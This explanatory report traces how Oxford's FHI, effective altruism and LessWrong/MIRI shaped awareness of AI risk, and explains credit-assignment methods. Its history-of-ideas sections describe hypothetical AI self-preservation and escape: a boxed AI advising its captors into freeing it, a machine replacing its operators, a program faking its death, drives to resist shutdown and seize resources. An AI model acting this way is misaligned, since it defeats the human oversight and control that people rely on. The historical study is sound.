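# How Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, effective altruism and LessWrong each contributed to awareness of AI risk

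## The three groups and the credit in dispute

AI risk is the danger that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who take it seriously expect machines to surpass humans at most kinds of thinking, and doubt that anyone yet knows how to make such machines reliably do what people intend. The term doesn't cover other harms that people attribute to AI, such as lost jobs or faked videos. Journalists and critics often call AI risk a "rationalist" idea, after the community that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and LessWrong, the web forum he founded in 2009. This report examines whether that description is accurate.

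Kleske (2026), in *Rationalists*, traces the thinking of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, to one internet subculture. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), instead blames the AI industry itself for imposing the story of AI risk on the public. Ball was writing after Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Ball pointed out that such warnings were years old and had come from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, Yudkowsky and the Nobel-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Neither writer means the attribution as a compliment, and much of the dispute over credit for AI risk is also about blame.

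The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute that Bostrom ran at Oxford, studied the same danger as Yudkowsky's circle in much the same years. So did people in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good.

### Who the groups are

The oldest organization in this history is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its founders set out to build AI, not to warn people about it. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's tax forms gave its purpose until 2006 as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI that would stay good for people. He came to think that an AI without that property could be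 catastrophic, and the institute concentrated on the danger from about 2005, when it started operating in Silicon Valley. It remained tiny for years, and in 2011 its offices were four apartments in Berkeley. It took its present name in 2013.

LessWrong grew out of *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about errors in human reasoning and how to avoid them. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became its main writers in November 2006. In February 2009 Yudkowsky moved his posts to LessWrong, a new site where anyone could register and contribute. Those posts, known as the Sequences, explain cognitive biases, which are predictable mistakes of judgment, and Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability for revising a belief when new evidence comes in. The people who gathered around them are called rationalists, but they are unrelated to the school of philosophy that descends from Descartes. They typically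 write long online essays and debate them in the comments, and MIRI added technical papers.

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with three years of initial funding from James Martin, a donor with a strong interest in the dangers of the present century. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of the institute's researchers, describes a group of philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists whom Bostrom tried to shield from ordinary academic pressures so that they could study very large questions about civilization. Their output was still recognizably academic. Sandberg counts 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007, from an institute that in its early years had three salaried researchers besides its director.

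AI took time to become the main subject at FHI. Much of the institute's early work was on the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory. The staff also studied existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential, and AI was one of several. Sandberg dates the turn towards AI to a conference in January 2011, three years before Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence*. The institute grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and in late 2023 it declined to renew the remaining contracts.

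Effective altruism is harder to define, because it is a movement with many organizations and no single head. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) describes it as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and then acting on the findings. The movement also began in Oxford. Toby Ord, a philosopher who also worked at FHI, founded Giving What We Can in 2009, and its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they think most effective. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on choosing careers that do good, followed in October 2011.

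The two organizations then needed an umbrella organization and a name for it. MacAskill records that seventeen people voted on the name on 3 December 2011, while *Timeline of effective altruism* dates the vote to 5 December. The shortlist also included "rational", "optimal" and "evidence-based", but "effective" won. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our history* traces the movement's name to that decision.

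Effective altruists typically compare whole problems, such as malaria and AI risk, to decide where money and careers would do the most good. They call this cause prioritization, and it guides their career advice and grants. Open Philanthropy is the largest funder using this approach to support AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to reduce AI risk. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell 2017). It became independent in June 2017 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

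When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) set out the three tests it applies to a cause. Importance is how many individuals the problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how much philanthropic money it already attracts, since an extra dollar usually does more where there are few others. Tractability is how much more progress funding could buy. Coefficient Giving uses these tests to weigh AI against lead poisoning, farm animal welfare and other causes, more than a dozen in all. MIRI didn't have to weigh AI against other causes, because it existed to work on AI.

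The groups overlap. Ord is one example, and *Overcoming Bias*, the blog from which LessWrong grew, is another. Hanson was a research associate of FHI, and Sandberg lists the blog among the institute's own outreach, so Oxford and the rationalists can both claim it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2000 | Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute, later MIRI |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds FHI at Oxford |
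| November 2006 | The group blog *Overcoming Bias* begins |
| February 2009 | Yudkowsky launches LessWrong |
| 2009 | Giving What We Can begins in Oxford |
| Late 2011 | 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism begin; the movement gets its name |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| June 2017 | Open Philanthropy becomes independent of GiveWell |
| Late 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
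| April 2024 | Oxford closes FHI |
| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving |

### Four answers

The claim that AI risk is a rationalist idea is strongest when applied to Yudkowsky. He was writing about the danger at length when universities and foundations had little interest in it, and he was willing to look foolish for doing so. He had few readers, but they mattered because some of them went on to do the research, fund it or start AI companies. On this account, everyone who came later, however prestigious their institution, adopted a position that Yudkowsky had already worked out and defended.

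Bostrom's supporters can grant most of that and still argue that the hard part was getting people in power to take the arguments seriously. A professor or civil servant who took up a topic that sounded like science fiction could defend the choice by pointing to an Oxford philosopher publishing in the usual academic forms, but not to a self-taught writer with a blog. Sandberg recalls that many of FHI's subjects once met with "sneers of derision" and some years later had become acceptable to discuss. He is careful about how much of this change he credits to FHI. He warns that his history is neither complete nor unbiased, and he attributes much of the work of building these fields to people outside the institute.

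Effective altruists brought money and people to work on AI risk, which academic respectability alone does not guarantee. The movement weighed AI against other causes on a common scale, giving donors and graduates who had never cared about AI a reason to choose it. It then supplied the grants and career advice that let them act on that choice. MacAskill wrote that in 2016 the community gave "significant impetus and support" to technical AI safety as a mainstream part of machine learning, the branch of computer science behind modern AI. Coefficient Giving makes the stronger claim that it "jumpstarted" the field from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Both are describing their own movement's success, so these statements show what effective altruists claim but not yet whether they are right.

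The three groups may also have made little difference. Once machines could hold conversations and write software, people would have asked what happens when such machines outdo their makers, and the engineers building them would have been among the first to ask. The worry is fairly obvious, so if Yudkowsky and Bostrom had worked on other subjects, somebody else would have written similar essays and a similar book, perhaps a few years later and in a different vocabulary. People who hold this view can accept that the three groups were early, but they dispute that being early changed the outcome.

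Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the effective altruists could all deserve credit, since writing an argument, vouching for it and funding work on it are separate contributions. Another view is that progress in AI would have made people aware of the risk anyway. If that is right, all three deserve less credit.

### Awareness, acceptance and action

People disagree partly because they credit the groups with different things. "AI risk awareness" usually covers both how many people and institutions know of AI risk and how many take it seriously, but they can know of it without taking it seriously.

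Awareness, in the narrow sense, means having heard the claim that AI could threaten humanity. *The Terminator* brought the idea to cinemas in 1984 with Skynet, an AI that tries to exterminate humanity, but viewers could understand the idea without believing it. Acceptance means judging that the danger is real enough to deserve serious thought. Action means committing resources to addressing it, such as a career, a grant or a minister's time, or passing a law that costs companies money.

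People can accept the argument for AI risk without acting on it. A professor of machine learning may find it sound but return to image recognition because there is no funding for other work and no journal would publish it. People can also act without being convinced. A doctoral student may join an AI safety project because it pays, and a government may open an AI safety office because neighbouring countries have.

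Sandberg's description of how FHI tried to build new fields gives practical examples of awareness, acceptance and action. To raise awareness of an issue, the staff approached members of the public, policymakers, entrepreneurs and researchers. To win acceptance, they tried to convince practitioners that the topic was worth studying and that progress on it was possible. Action included research agendas, new organizations and money that, with luck, the staff could help steer towards the subject. These stages can happen in a different order. A grant can pay for technical papers, which can then persuade computer scientists who would never have read LessWrong.

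Credit depends as much on the audience as on the outcome. A programmer reading blogs in 2009, a machine learning professor in 2015 and a minister preparing for a summit in 2023 had different reasons to listen, and different people could reach them. Yudkowsky's claim to credit is mainly that he persuaded a small number of early readers to accept the risk, while Bostrom's is that he persuaded academics and officials. Effective altruists have their strongest claim to credit for action on the risk.

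Progress in AI seems a natural cause of awareness, since anyone who has used a chatbot can wonder about its successors without prompting from philosophers. It is much less clear that the same progress would have produced trained researchers with written proposals by the time governments sought them.

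## What it means to give a movement credit

People who credit Yudkowsky with awareness of AI risk sometimes mean that he made the argument early, and sometimes that nobody would be worried without him. Either claim could be true while the other is false. Credit given to FHI and effective altruism is ambiguous in the same way, so it helps to define "credit" before weighing the evidence.

### Three measures

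Priority is credit for stating an idea first. To award it, a historian has to define the idea, find the earliest record of each person stating it, and compare the dates. The answer can depend on how the idea is worded, since "machines might one day overpower us" is much older than any detailed argument for why they would. Priority goes entirely to the earliest person, even if nobody read their work.

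Counterfactual credit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the contributor. If *v* is the size of a result, *N* is everyone who contributed to it and *i* is one contributor, then:

counterfactual credit of *i* = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

A campaign that won 100 votes, and would have won 60 without its treasurer, owes the treasurer 40.

The Shapley value divides a joint result among the people who produced it. It comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how groups can share what they gain by working together. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, and note how much the result grows when each one arrives. Then repeat this for every order in which they could have arrived. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of the amounts they added:

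Shapley value of *i* = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(*P* with *i*) − *v*(*P*)]

*n* is the number of contributors and *n*! is the number of possible orders, which is six for three contributors. *P* is the set of contributors who arrived before *i* in a given order, and Σ means the sum over all the orders.

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) urged effective altruists to use the Shapley formula instead of counterfactual credit. The formula is appealing because its shares always add up to the total. Interchangeable contributors get equal shares, anyone who never adds anything gets nothing, and a person's credits for two separate results can be added together. No other formula has all of these properties.

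Sempere's example is the invention of calculus. Newton and Leibniz each worked it out, so if one of them hadn't, the world would still have had calculus from the other. Each man's counterfactual credit is therefore zero, which leaves nobody with credit for calculus. Under the Shapley value, each gets half the credit.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Writers, academics and funders try to persuade 100 officials to take AI risk seriously, and their success depends on which of the three groups take part.

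| Who takes part | Officials persuaded |
|---|---|
| Writers | 10 |
| Academics | 10 |
| Funders | 0 |
| Writers and academics | 40 |
| Writers and funders | 30 |
| Academics and funders | 30 |
| All three | 100 |

The academics and funders would have persuaded 30 officials without the writers, so the writers' counterfactual credit is 100 − 30 = 70. The same calculation gives the academics 100 − 30 = 70 and the funders 100 − 40 = 60. These credits add up to 200, although there were only 100 officials to persuade.

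The Shapley values take more steps to calculate. Suppose the writers arrive first, then the academics, then the funders. The writers persuade 10 officials, the academics add 30 by raising the total to 40, and the funders add 60 by raising it to 100. The same calculation applies to the other five orders.

| Order of arrival | Writers add | Academics add | Funders add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, academics, funders | 10 | 30 | 60 |
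| Writers, funders, academics | 10 | 70 | 20 |
| Academics, writers, funders | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Academics, funders, writers | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Funders, writers, academics | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Funders, academics, writers | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Sum | 220 | 220 | 160 |
| Average (sum ÷ 6) | 36.7 | 36.7 | 26.7 |

Apart from rounding, the averages add up to 100.

A total of 200 can be correct. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* describes a debater who wins by the votes of two judges out of three. The debater and both of those judges were each necessary to the win, so each can truthfully claim all of it. Counterfactual credits mislead only when someone reads them as shares of a total. A foundation may be right that 60 of the 100 officials would not have changed their minds without its money, but it doesn't follow that everyone else was responsible for just 40.

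In this example both methods put the funders last, but under different assumptions they disagree. Suppose writers and academics can do each other's job, so that either group alone persuades 80 officials and the two together still persuade 80. Funders persuade nobody by themselves but add 20 to whatever the others achieve. Without the writers, the academics would still persuade the same number of officials, so the writers' counterfactual credit is zero, and so is the academics'. The funders' is 20, the highest of the three. The Shapley values are 43.3 for the writers, 43.3 for the academics and 13.3 for the funders, which puts the funders last. Credit for priority goes to whichever of the writers and academics published first, perhaps by a few months. Two people could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the funders mattered most or least, because they assign credit by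 different methods.

Credit therefore depends largely on how easily someone else could have stepped in. In Sempere's hiring example, three equally good applicants, who would all otherwise be idle, want one post. Each applicant's counterfactual credit for the work is zero, while the organization that created the post gets full counterfactual credit. The Shapley values are 75% for the organization and about 8% for each applicant. If there is only one applicant, the Shapley values are 50% each. People who entered AI safety when hardly anyone else wanted to have a much stronger claim to credit than they would in a crowded field.

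### Causes with a backup

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's rock then flies through the space where the bottle stood. Almost everyone would say that Suzy broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have broken it without her. Philosophers call it causal pre-emption when one cause produces the result before a backup can.

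One way to save the counterfactual test is to treat a bottle breaking now and a bottle breaking a moment later as different events, so that Suzy was necessary to the earlier one. The philosopher David Lewis, who developed the best-known counterfactual theory of causation, thought this produced far too many causes. If a man eats dinner and then drinks poison, the full stomach may slow his death, but we wouldn't say that dinner killed him. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett described December rain that delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain caused the delay, but people don't ordinarily call it a cause of the fire.

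Bennett's distinction is useful for AI risk, where the gap between a cause and its backup could be years. A group may have brought awareness forward considerably without being necessary to it, so a claim of counterfactual credit needs a date. Suppose a group persuades most computer scientists of the risk in year 10, and others would have persuaded them in year 15. In year 12, the group's counterfactual credit is the whole change of opinion. By year 20 it may be nothing, unless people used the extra five years for something that lasted, such as training researchers or writing proposals that a government later adopted.

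There is good evidence that if one person hadn't come up with an idea, someone else often would have. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton pointed to thousands of cases in which scientists made similar discoveries independently. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, also sociologists, had listed some 150 of them in 1922. Merton took such cases to suggest a hypothesis that, he noted, several people had reached independently: discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

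The condition about attention is the doubtful one for AI risk. Few researchers were looking at the problem in the 2000s, and the three groups claim much of their contribution was to draw researchers' attention to it. Progress in AI would probably have done so eventually, and might have led Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, to raise the problem without the three groups. Merton's cases also concern discovery. Spreading an idea takes persuasion and money as well, and those can be missing long after several people have had the idea.

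### Hard cases

A historian who credits both FHI and effective altruism with everything Toby Ord did will count his work twice. Open Philanthropy had the same problem in 2020, when it asked 217 people who worked on AI risk and related causes, or were interested in doing so, what had most increased the good they could expect to do. Some named training programmes that MIRI ran jointly with the Center for Applied Rationality, a rationalist teaching organization, and Open Philanthropy gave each organization half the credit. An even split is a reasonable convention, but it is more informative to treat the person as a contributor in their own right and ask what each group provided, such as a salary, an audience or an introduction to the subject.

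One group may also have helped create another, as GiveWell did with Open Philanthropy. If Open Philanthropy's grants would not have existed without GiveWell, both organizations can claim full counterfactual credit for the same grants. Under the Shapley value, they would split the credit, and each share would shrink as the chain got longer. Sempere imagines a charity saving a life with the help of an evaluator, a philosopher who popularizes giving, and a donor. If all four are necessary, each gets credit for a quarter of a life. The formula doesn't specify where the chain should begin, so anyone tracing FHI's influence could add its first donor, James Martin, and then whoever interested Martin in the subject.

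Credit doesn't always pass along a chain of causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hiker who sees a boulder falling towards him, ducks, and walks on. The boulder made him duck, and ducking let him keep walking, but it seems odd to credit the boulder for his walk. Similarly, suppose an alarming essay put officials off AI risk, and this prompted a patient academic to do work that won them back. It would seem odd to credit the essay for their renewed interest, because they would have been just as interested without it.

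Someone who warned that AI would be immensely powerful may regret speaking up if the warning also encouraged people to build it. Regret doesn't change what they caused, so they still get credit for raising awareness, but the harm should be counted separately. Both counterfactual credit and Shapley values can be negative. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of a harmful AI model, together doing 10 million units of damage. Each person's counterfactual blame is zero, because the other nine would have done the damage anyway. Under the Shapley value, each is responsible for a million units, which seems much closer to the truth.

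Combining help and harm into one number hides information. In the Open Philanthropy survey, a respondent could report that an organization had both helped them and slightly hindered them. The analysts scored this as +3 and −1 and took the average, +1, which was also the score for a respondent whom the organization had only slightly helped.

### Objections to Shapley division

The most obvious objection is that the values are guesses. The worked example needed a value for each of seven combinations of contributors, but only one combination occurs in any real history. Ten contributors would require 1,023 values. Counterfactual credit also relies on imaginary histories, but only one for each contributor.

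Open Philanthropy's survey, though not a Shapley calculation, shows how uncertain such figures can be even when people are willing to say what influenced them. The analysts measured influence in four ways. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents judged a list of organizations and writings, but 13th or 15th when they had to name influences unprompted. The analysts advised readers to mostly ignore this ranking, because Open Philanthropy had run the survey and they couldn't tell whether respondents were crediting it for other organizations it funded. They also weighted each respondent by the expected value of that person's career, and stressed that this involved a lot of guesswork.

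A defender of the Shapley value can reply that every claim about credit depends on guesses like these, and that putting them in a table at least makes them explicit and shows which ones matter. If writers and academics together could have persuaded 80 officials in the original example instead of 40, the funders' Shapley value would halve from 26.7 to 13.3. How much credit the funders deserve therefore depends largely on how much the others would have achieved without money.

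A harder problem is that the shares depend on how one groups the contributors. Suppose the writers in the example are really a forum and an institute, and neither achieves anything without the other. Counted separately, they get 23.3 each, or 46.7 together, compared with 36.7 when counted as one contributor. The academics fall to 31.7 and the funders to 21.7, even though the history is the same. Leaving contributors out matters just as much. The example omits the engineers whose progress made the danger believable, and including them would reduce everyone else's share.

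Sempere accepts that grouping matters and tests how much with an invented case. A government vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 people if the government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten separate agencies. The charity achieves more per dollar than the government either way. For AI risk, this suggests trying several groupings and trusting only the conclusions that hold in all of them.

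Using shares of credit to decide what to do can also lead to bad choices. The magazine Philosophy Now retells a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a hundred miners are trapped and it takes four people to raise the lift. Four are already willing, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people alone elsewhere. If all five divided the credit equally, the fifth would get credit for 20 lives by joining and 10 by leaving, but joining would save no additional miners and the ten others would die. The Shapley value isn't an equal division, but someone who seeks the largest share without checking what others have already committed to do could make the same mistake. This objection matters a great deal to a donor choosing a grant, but much less to a historian dividing credit for past events.

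Nobody can fill in the table for the real history of AI risk, so exact shares are out of reach. The measures still suggest what to ask about each kind of contribution:

- What was the result, and which people came to know of AI risk, accept it or act on it?
- Who did it first, and did those who came later learn from them or get there independently?
- Who else could have done it, and how much later?
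- What did people do with the time gained?
- Which other contributions did it need in order to work?
- Did it also do harm?
- Does the answer change with a different grouping of the contributors?

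## Who first made the arguments

Most of the arguments behind AI safety research are older than the field, and people were already writing about machines taking over from humanity in the age of steam. Accounts of the research field itself often begin with two more recent figures, which is reasonable. Roytburg and Miller (2025), for example, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to "philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky" and describe effective altruism as an influence on its course.

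### The forerunners

On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" and written by Samuel Butler, later famous as a novelist. The letter treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving far faster than animals because people kept improving the designs. Machines were becoming better at regulating themselves, and Butler expected them eventually to rule the earth. He ended by urging people to destroy every machine.

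The letter is partly a joke, and Butler didn't predict extinction. He reasoned that machines would need people to feed and repair them, so they would look after us about as well as we look after horses and dogs. He also expected them to be free of jealousy, greed and other human vices. Later writers had to explain why machines might not need us or might not treat us kindly. But Butler has a good claim to being the first to describe one half of AI risk, the permanent loss of human control.

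In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described checkers programs that learned by studying past games and adjusting their strategy. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener thought such machines brought closer the catastrophe that Butler had foreseen.

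Wiener worried that a machine could act too fast for its operators to understand what it was doing and switch it off in time. The outcome would then depend on whether they had given it the right goal. He imagined a learning machine that controls a country's missiles after training on war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine could win on points and destroy the country. He compared this to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

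*Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a much later LessWrong post, records its author's surprise at how closely Wiener's concerns match the forum's. That surprise suggests that at least some people on LessWrong had come to these ideas without reading him.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War, argued that machines might overtake people suddenly. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outperformed people at every intellectual task would be better than them at designing machines, and could design one better than itself. That machine could do the same, and so on, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

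History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* dates the singularity concept to a 1965 paper by Good. It quotes his remark that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, but omits his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

Good had made the argument earlier. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes him in 1959 describing an "explosion" that might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. John von Neumann, a founder of computer science, had come close to the argument in lectures in 1949, when he spoke of automata that build ever more complex automata. In 1951, Turing expected machines to take control at some stage.

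Good's argument gives a reason to expect improvement but doesn't establish how fast it would be. If each improvement were harder to find than the last, machines could keep getting better for decades without anything like an explosion. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about this in 2008, and Hanson expected more gradual change.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, took Good's argument to a much wider audience. According to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he wrote about the "Singularity", his name for the moment when technology creates intelligence greater than ours, in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium ten years later, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if the Singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030. He listed human extinction among the possible results.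 He complained that Good hadn't pursued the most disturbing consequences, which is unfair given what Good wrote in 1959.

Vinge argued that people couldn't keep such a machine locked up. He compared it to a person confined at home by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over the years, that person could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He also thought that building rules into the machine's mind wouldn't work, because strict rules would make it less capable and competitors would build the version without them.

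### The mailing lists

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both came to the subject through transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. Transhumanists met on the Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991. Ough (2025) writes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg belonged to the Extropians and that Yudkowsky often corresponded with Bostrom. Hanson was also a member. Yudkowsky started a second list, SL4, in 2000, before either FHI or LessWrong existed.

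In 1998 Hanson invited Yudkowsky and 33 others to comment on Vinge's essay, and the discussion then moved to the Extropians mailing list. Yudkowsky thought another participant, Max More, was underestimating how different an AI's mind would be from a human one. He began writing a reply, which by 2000 had grown into his first long account of how to build a machine that would improve itself and stay friendly.

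The lists make it hard to tell who thought of an idea first. Muehlhauser wrote that members had agreed to keep posts from before 1998 private. The programmer Wei Dai then found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the archive, and Muehlhauser replied that he had probably got the year wrong. The list's first years still have no public record. The order in which Bostrom and Yudkowsky published is therefore much clearer than the order in which they had their ideas. They also can't count as independent discoverers, since they were reading the same messages.

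Bostrom published his early papers while these discussions were going on. In "How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1998) he estimated when computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI, a range Sandberg gives as 2004 to 2024. He also expected AIs to help build better AIs, as Good had argued. His "Existential Risks" (2002) listed badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity could end. The list also included nuclear war and engineered diseases, so people with no interest in computers might come across the idea there.

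Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) was narrower and went much deeper. He treated the danger as the design problem of giving a machine good goals that would survive as it rewrote itself. The work was hard to follow and used terms he had invented. He cited few earlier authors. As late as January 2006 he maintained that there were no major works on the subject to cite, but Good's papers alone show that he was wrong.

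### Goals and subgoals

According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, a brilliant machine could pursue a worthless goal, and intelligence alone would not make machines good or an intelligence explosion harmless.

Bostrom argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a machine could understand morality perfectly and still not care about it. He accepted that a superintelligence could be better than people at moral reasoning, so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning at all, but pointed out that its designers would choose its original motives.

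Good assumed something similar to the orthogonality thesis in 1959, when he wrote that the important thing would be to give machines the aim of serving human beings. That would be unnecessary if the aim came with the intelligence. Yudkowsky's 2001 work depends on the same assumption. Bostrom named the thesis in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), and his FHI colleague Stuart Armstrong published a separate defence of it in 2013. The thesis is only that a brilliant machine with terrible goals is possible. Developers don't pick goals at random, so showing that such a machine is likely takes further argument.

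Instrumental convergence is the idea that machines with very different goals would share many subgoals. A machine built to cure a disease and one built to win at chess would both do better with more computing power, more money and nobody switching them off. They could pursue these things even if nobody programmed them to, and even at people's expense. The Singularity Institute described the danger as "indifference, not malice", because human survival depends on scarce resources that AIs could use for something else.

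In 1970, I. J. Good explained why keeping a hand on the power switch, as some people had suggested, might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. In *The Adolescence of P1*, a 1977 novel by Thomas J. Ryan, an intelligent computer program learns to preserve itself and acquire resources, and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret.

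Good described one machine and one subgoal, and Ryan was writing fiction. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro was the first to make the general claim, in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). He argued that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources, unless its designers took great care to prevent it. Bostrom's 2012 paper gave the idea its usual name and set out the shared subgoals, which include staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent and gaining resources.

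### Human values and paperclips

If goals don't come with intelligence, people have to supply them, and it is very hard to say exactly what we want. The robots in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) have orders to serve people and guard them from harm. They obey by interfering in every part of human life and lobotomizing anyone who resists. Wiener argued the same point in 1960. In 1974 the writer Versenyi applied it to Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to harm people. To follow the law, a robot would need almost unlimited knowledge of what is good or bad for people in any situation.

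Yudkowsky's main addition was a proposed way round the problem. In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) he suggested having the AI work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and act where those wishes agreed, rather than having programmers try to write out human values. He didn't show how to build such a machine, and people's wishes might not agree even if they knew more and thought faster.

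In 2008 Yudkowsky published two chapters, both written in 2006, in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press book that Bostrom co-edited. One covered biases that distort people's judgment of possible disasters. The other, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", brought together the intelligence explosion, the strangeness of artificial minds and the difficulty of giving them good goals. Most of the ideas in the AI chapter were already in his online writing, but the book made them available in university libraries.

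The best-known illustration of AI risk is a machine that makes paperclips. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make them. Without malice towards anyone, it turns first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. According to *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in LessWrong's encyclopedia, Bostrom was the first to describe this machine. LessWrong grew out of Yudkowsky's writing and has little reason to favour Bostrom, so this is good evidence that he published the example first, though someone could have used it earlier in an email.

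Bostrom had described a similar example in his 2002 paper, in which a machine turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person who asked. LessWrong's older *Paperclip maximizer* entry mentions another, Yudkowsky's 2008 example of an AI that tries to increase the number of smiles and fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

Wiener had come closest to Bostrom's paperclip maximizer with a story about a bottle factory. Its owner programs it to produce as many bottles as possible, and it bankrupts him with unsold stock before he realizes that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The factory can only make bottles, whereas Bostrom's machine is intelligent enough to take whatever it needs, so the same kind of mistake can destroy everyone. Bostrom chose a dull product so that readers would not mistake the machine for a villain, and he combined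 Wiener's problem with Good's intelligence explosion and the argument about shared subgoals.

### Formalizing an argument

Sandberg writes that FHI "formalized many discussions in the nascent AI safety community", and gives the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses as examples. His wording implies that people were discussing these ideas before FHI formalized them.

Formalizing these arguments was still a contribution. Someone can read Good's story about the power switch without drawing any conclusion about other machines, but a stated thesis covers all machines of a certain kind, so critics can look for exceptions. It is also easier to see how the two theses fit together than it was when the ideas were scattered across emails and novels. The first removes a reason to expect good behaviour from a very intelligent machine, and the second gives a reason to expect dangerous behaviour.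 One later critic, Eric Drexler, worked at FHI itself, according to Sandberg. In 2019 Drexler argued that many uses of AI have little need for a system with goals of its own, which limits how far either thesis applies.

In 2001 Yudkowsky discussed "selective support", the idea of developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Bostrom called this "differential technological development" in 2002, and that is the name people remember. His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, did something similar for the subject as a whole. Brundage (2015), reviewing it in the journal *Futures*, found it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature, but that doesn't mean Bostrom had the ideas first.

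### The dispute of 2012

LessWrong readers disagreed about how much of this history to credit to Yudkowsky. In March 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, posted a history of AI risk on the forum. He gave Yudkowsky a long section that covered his childhood reading and test scores, and apologized in the text for the imbalance, explaining that the two worked together.

One reader laughed out loud at that section and objected that it was too early to treat Yudkowsky as a great historical figure, and that posts like this were why people accused the forum of worshipping him. Another thought it read like a school history textbook. Others wanted Muehlhauser to give Vinge more credit and to mention that Vinge was a professor of computer science, since people often dismissed AI risk as science fiction.

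Muehlhauser published his timeline of early ideas on 31 March. He introduced it by saying that the ideas had developed over decades as they passed from person to person, and hadn't appeared all at once in the minds of "a Few Great Men". When Wei Dai asked whether the exercise was worth the time, he replied that it could reduce unwarranted hero worship and show how often people reached these conclusions independently.

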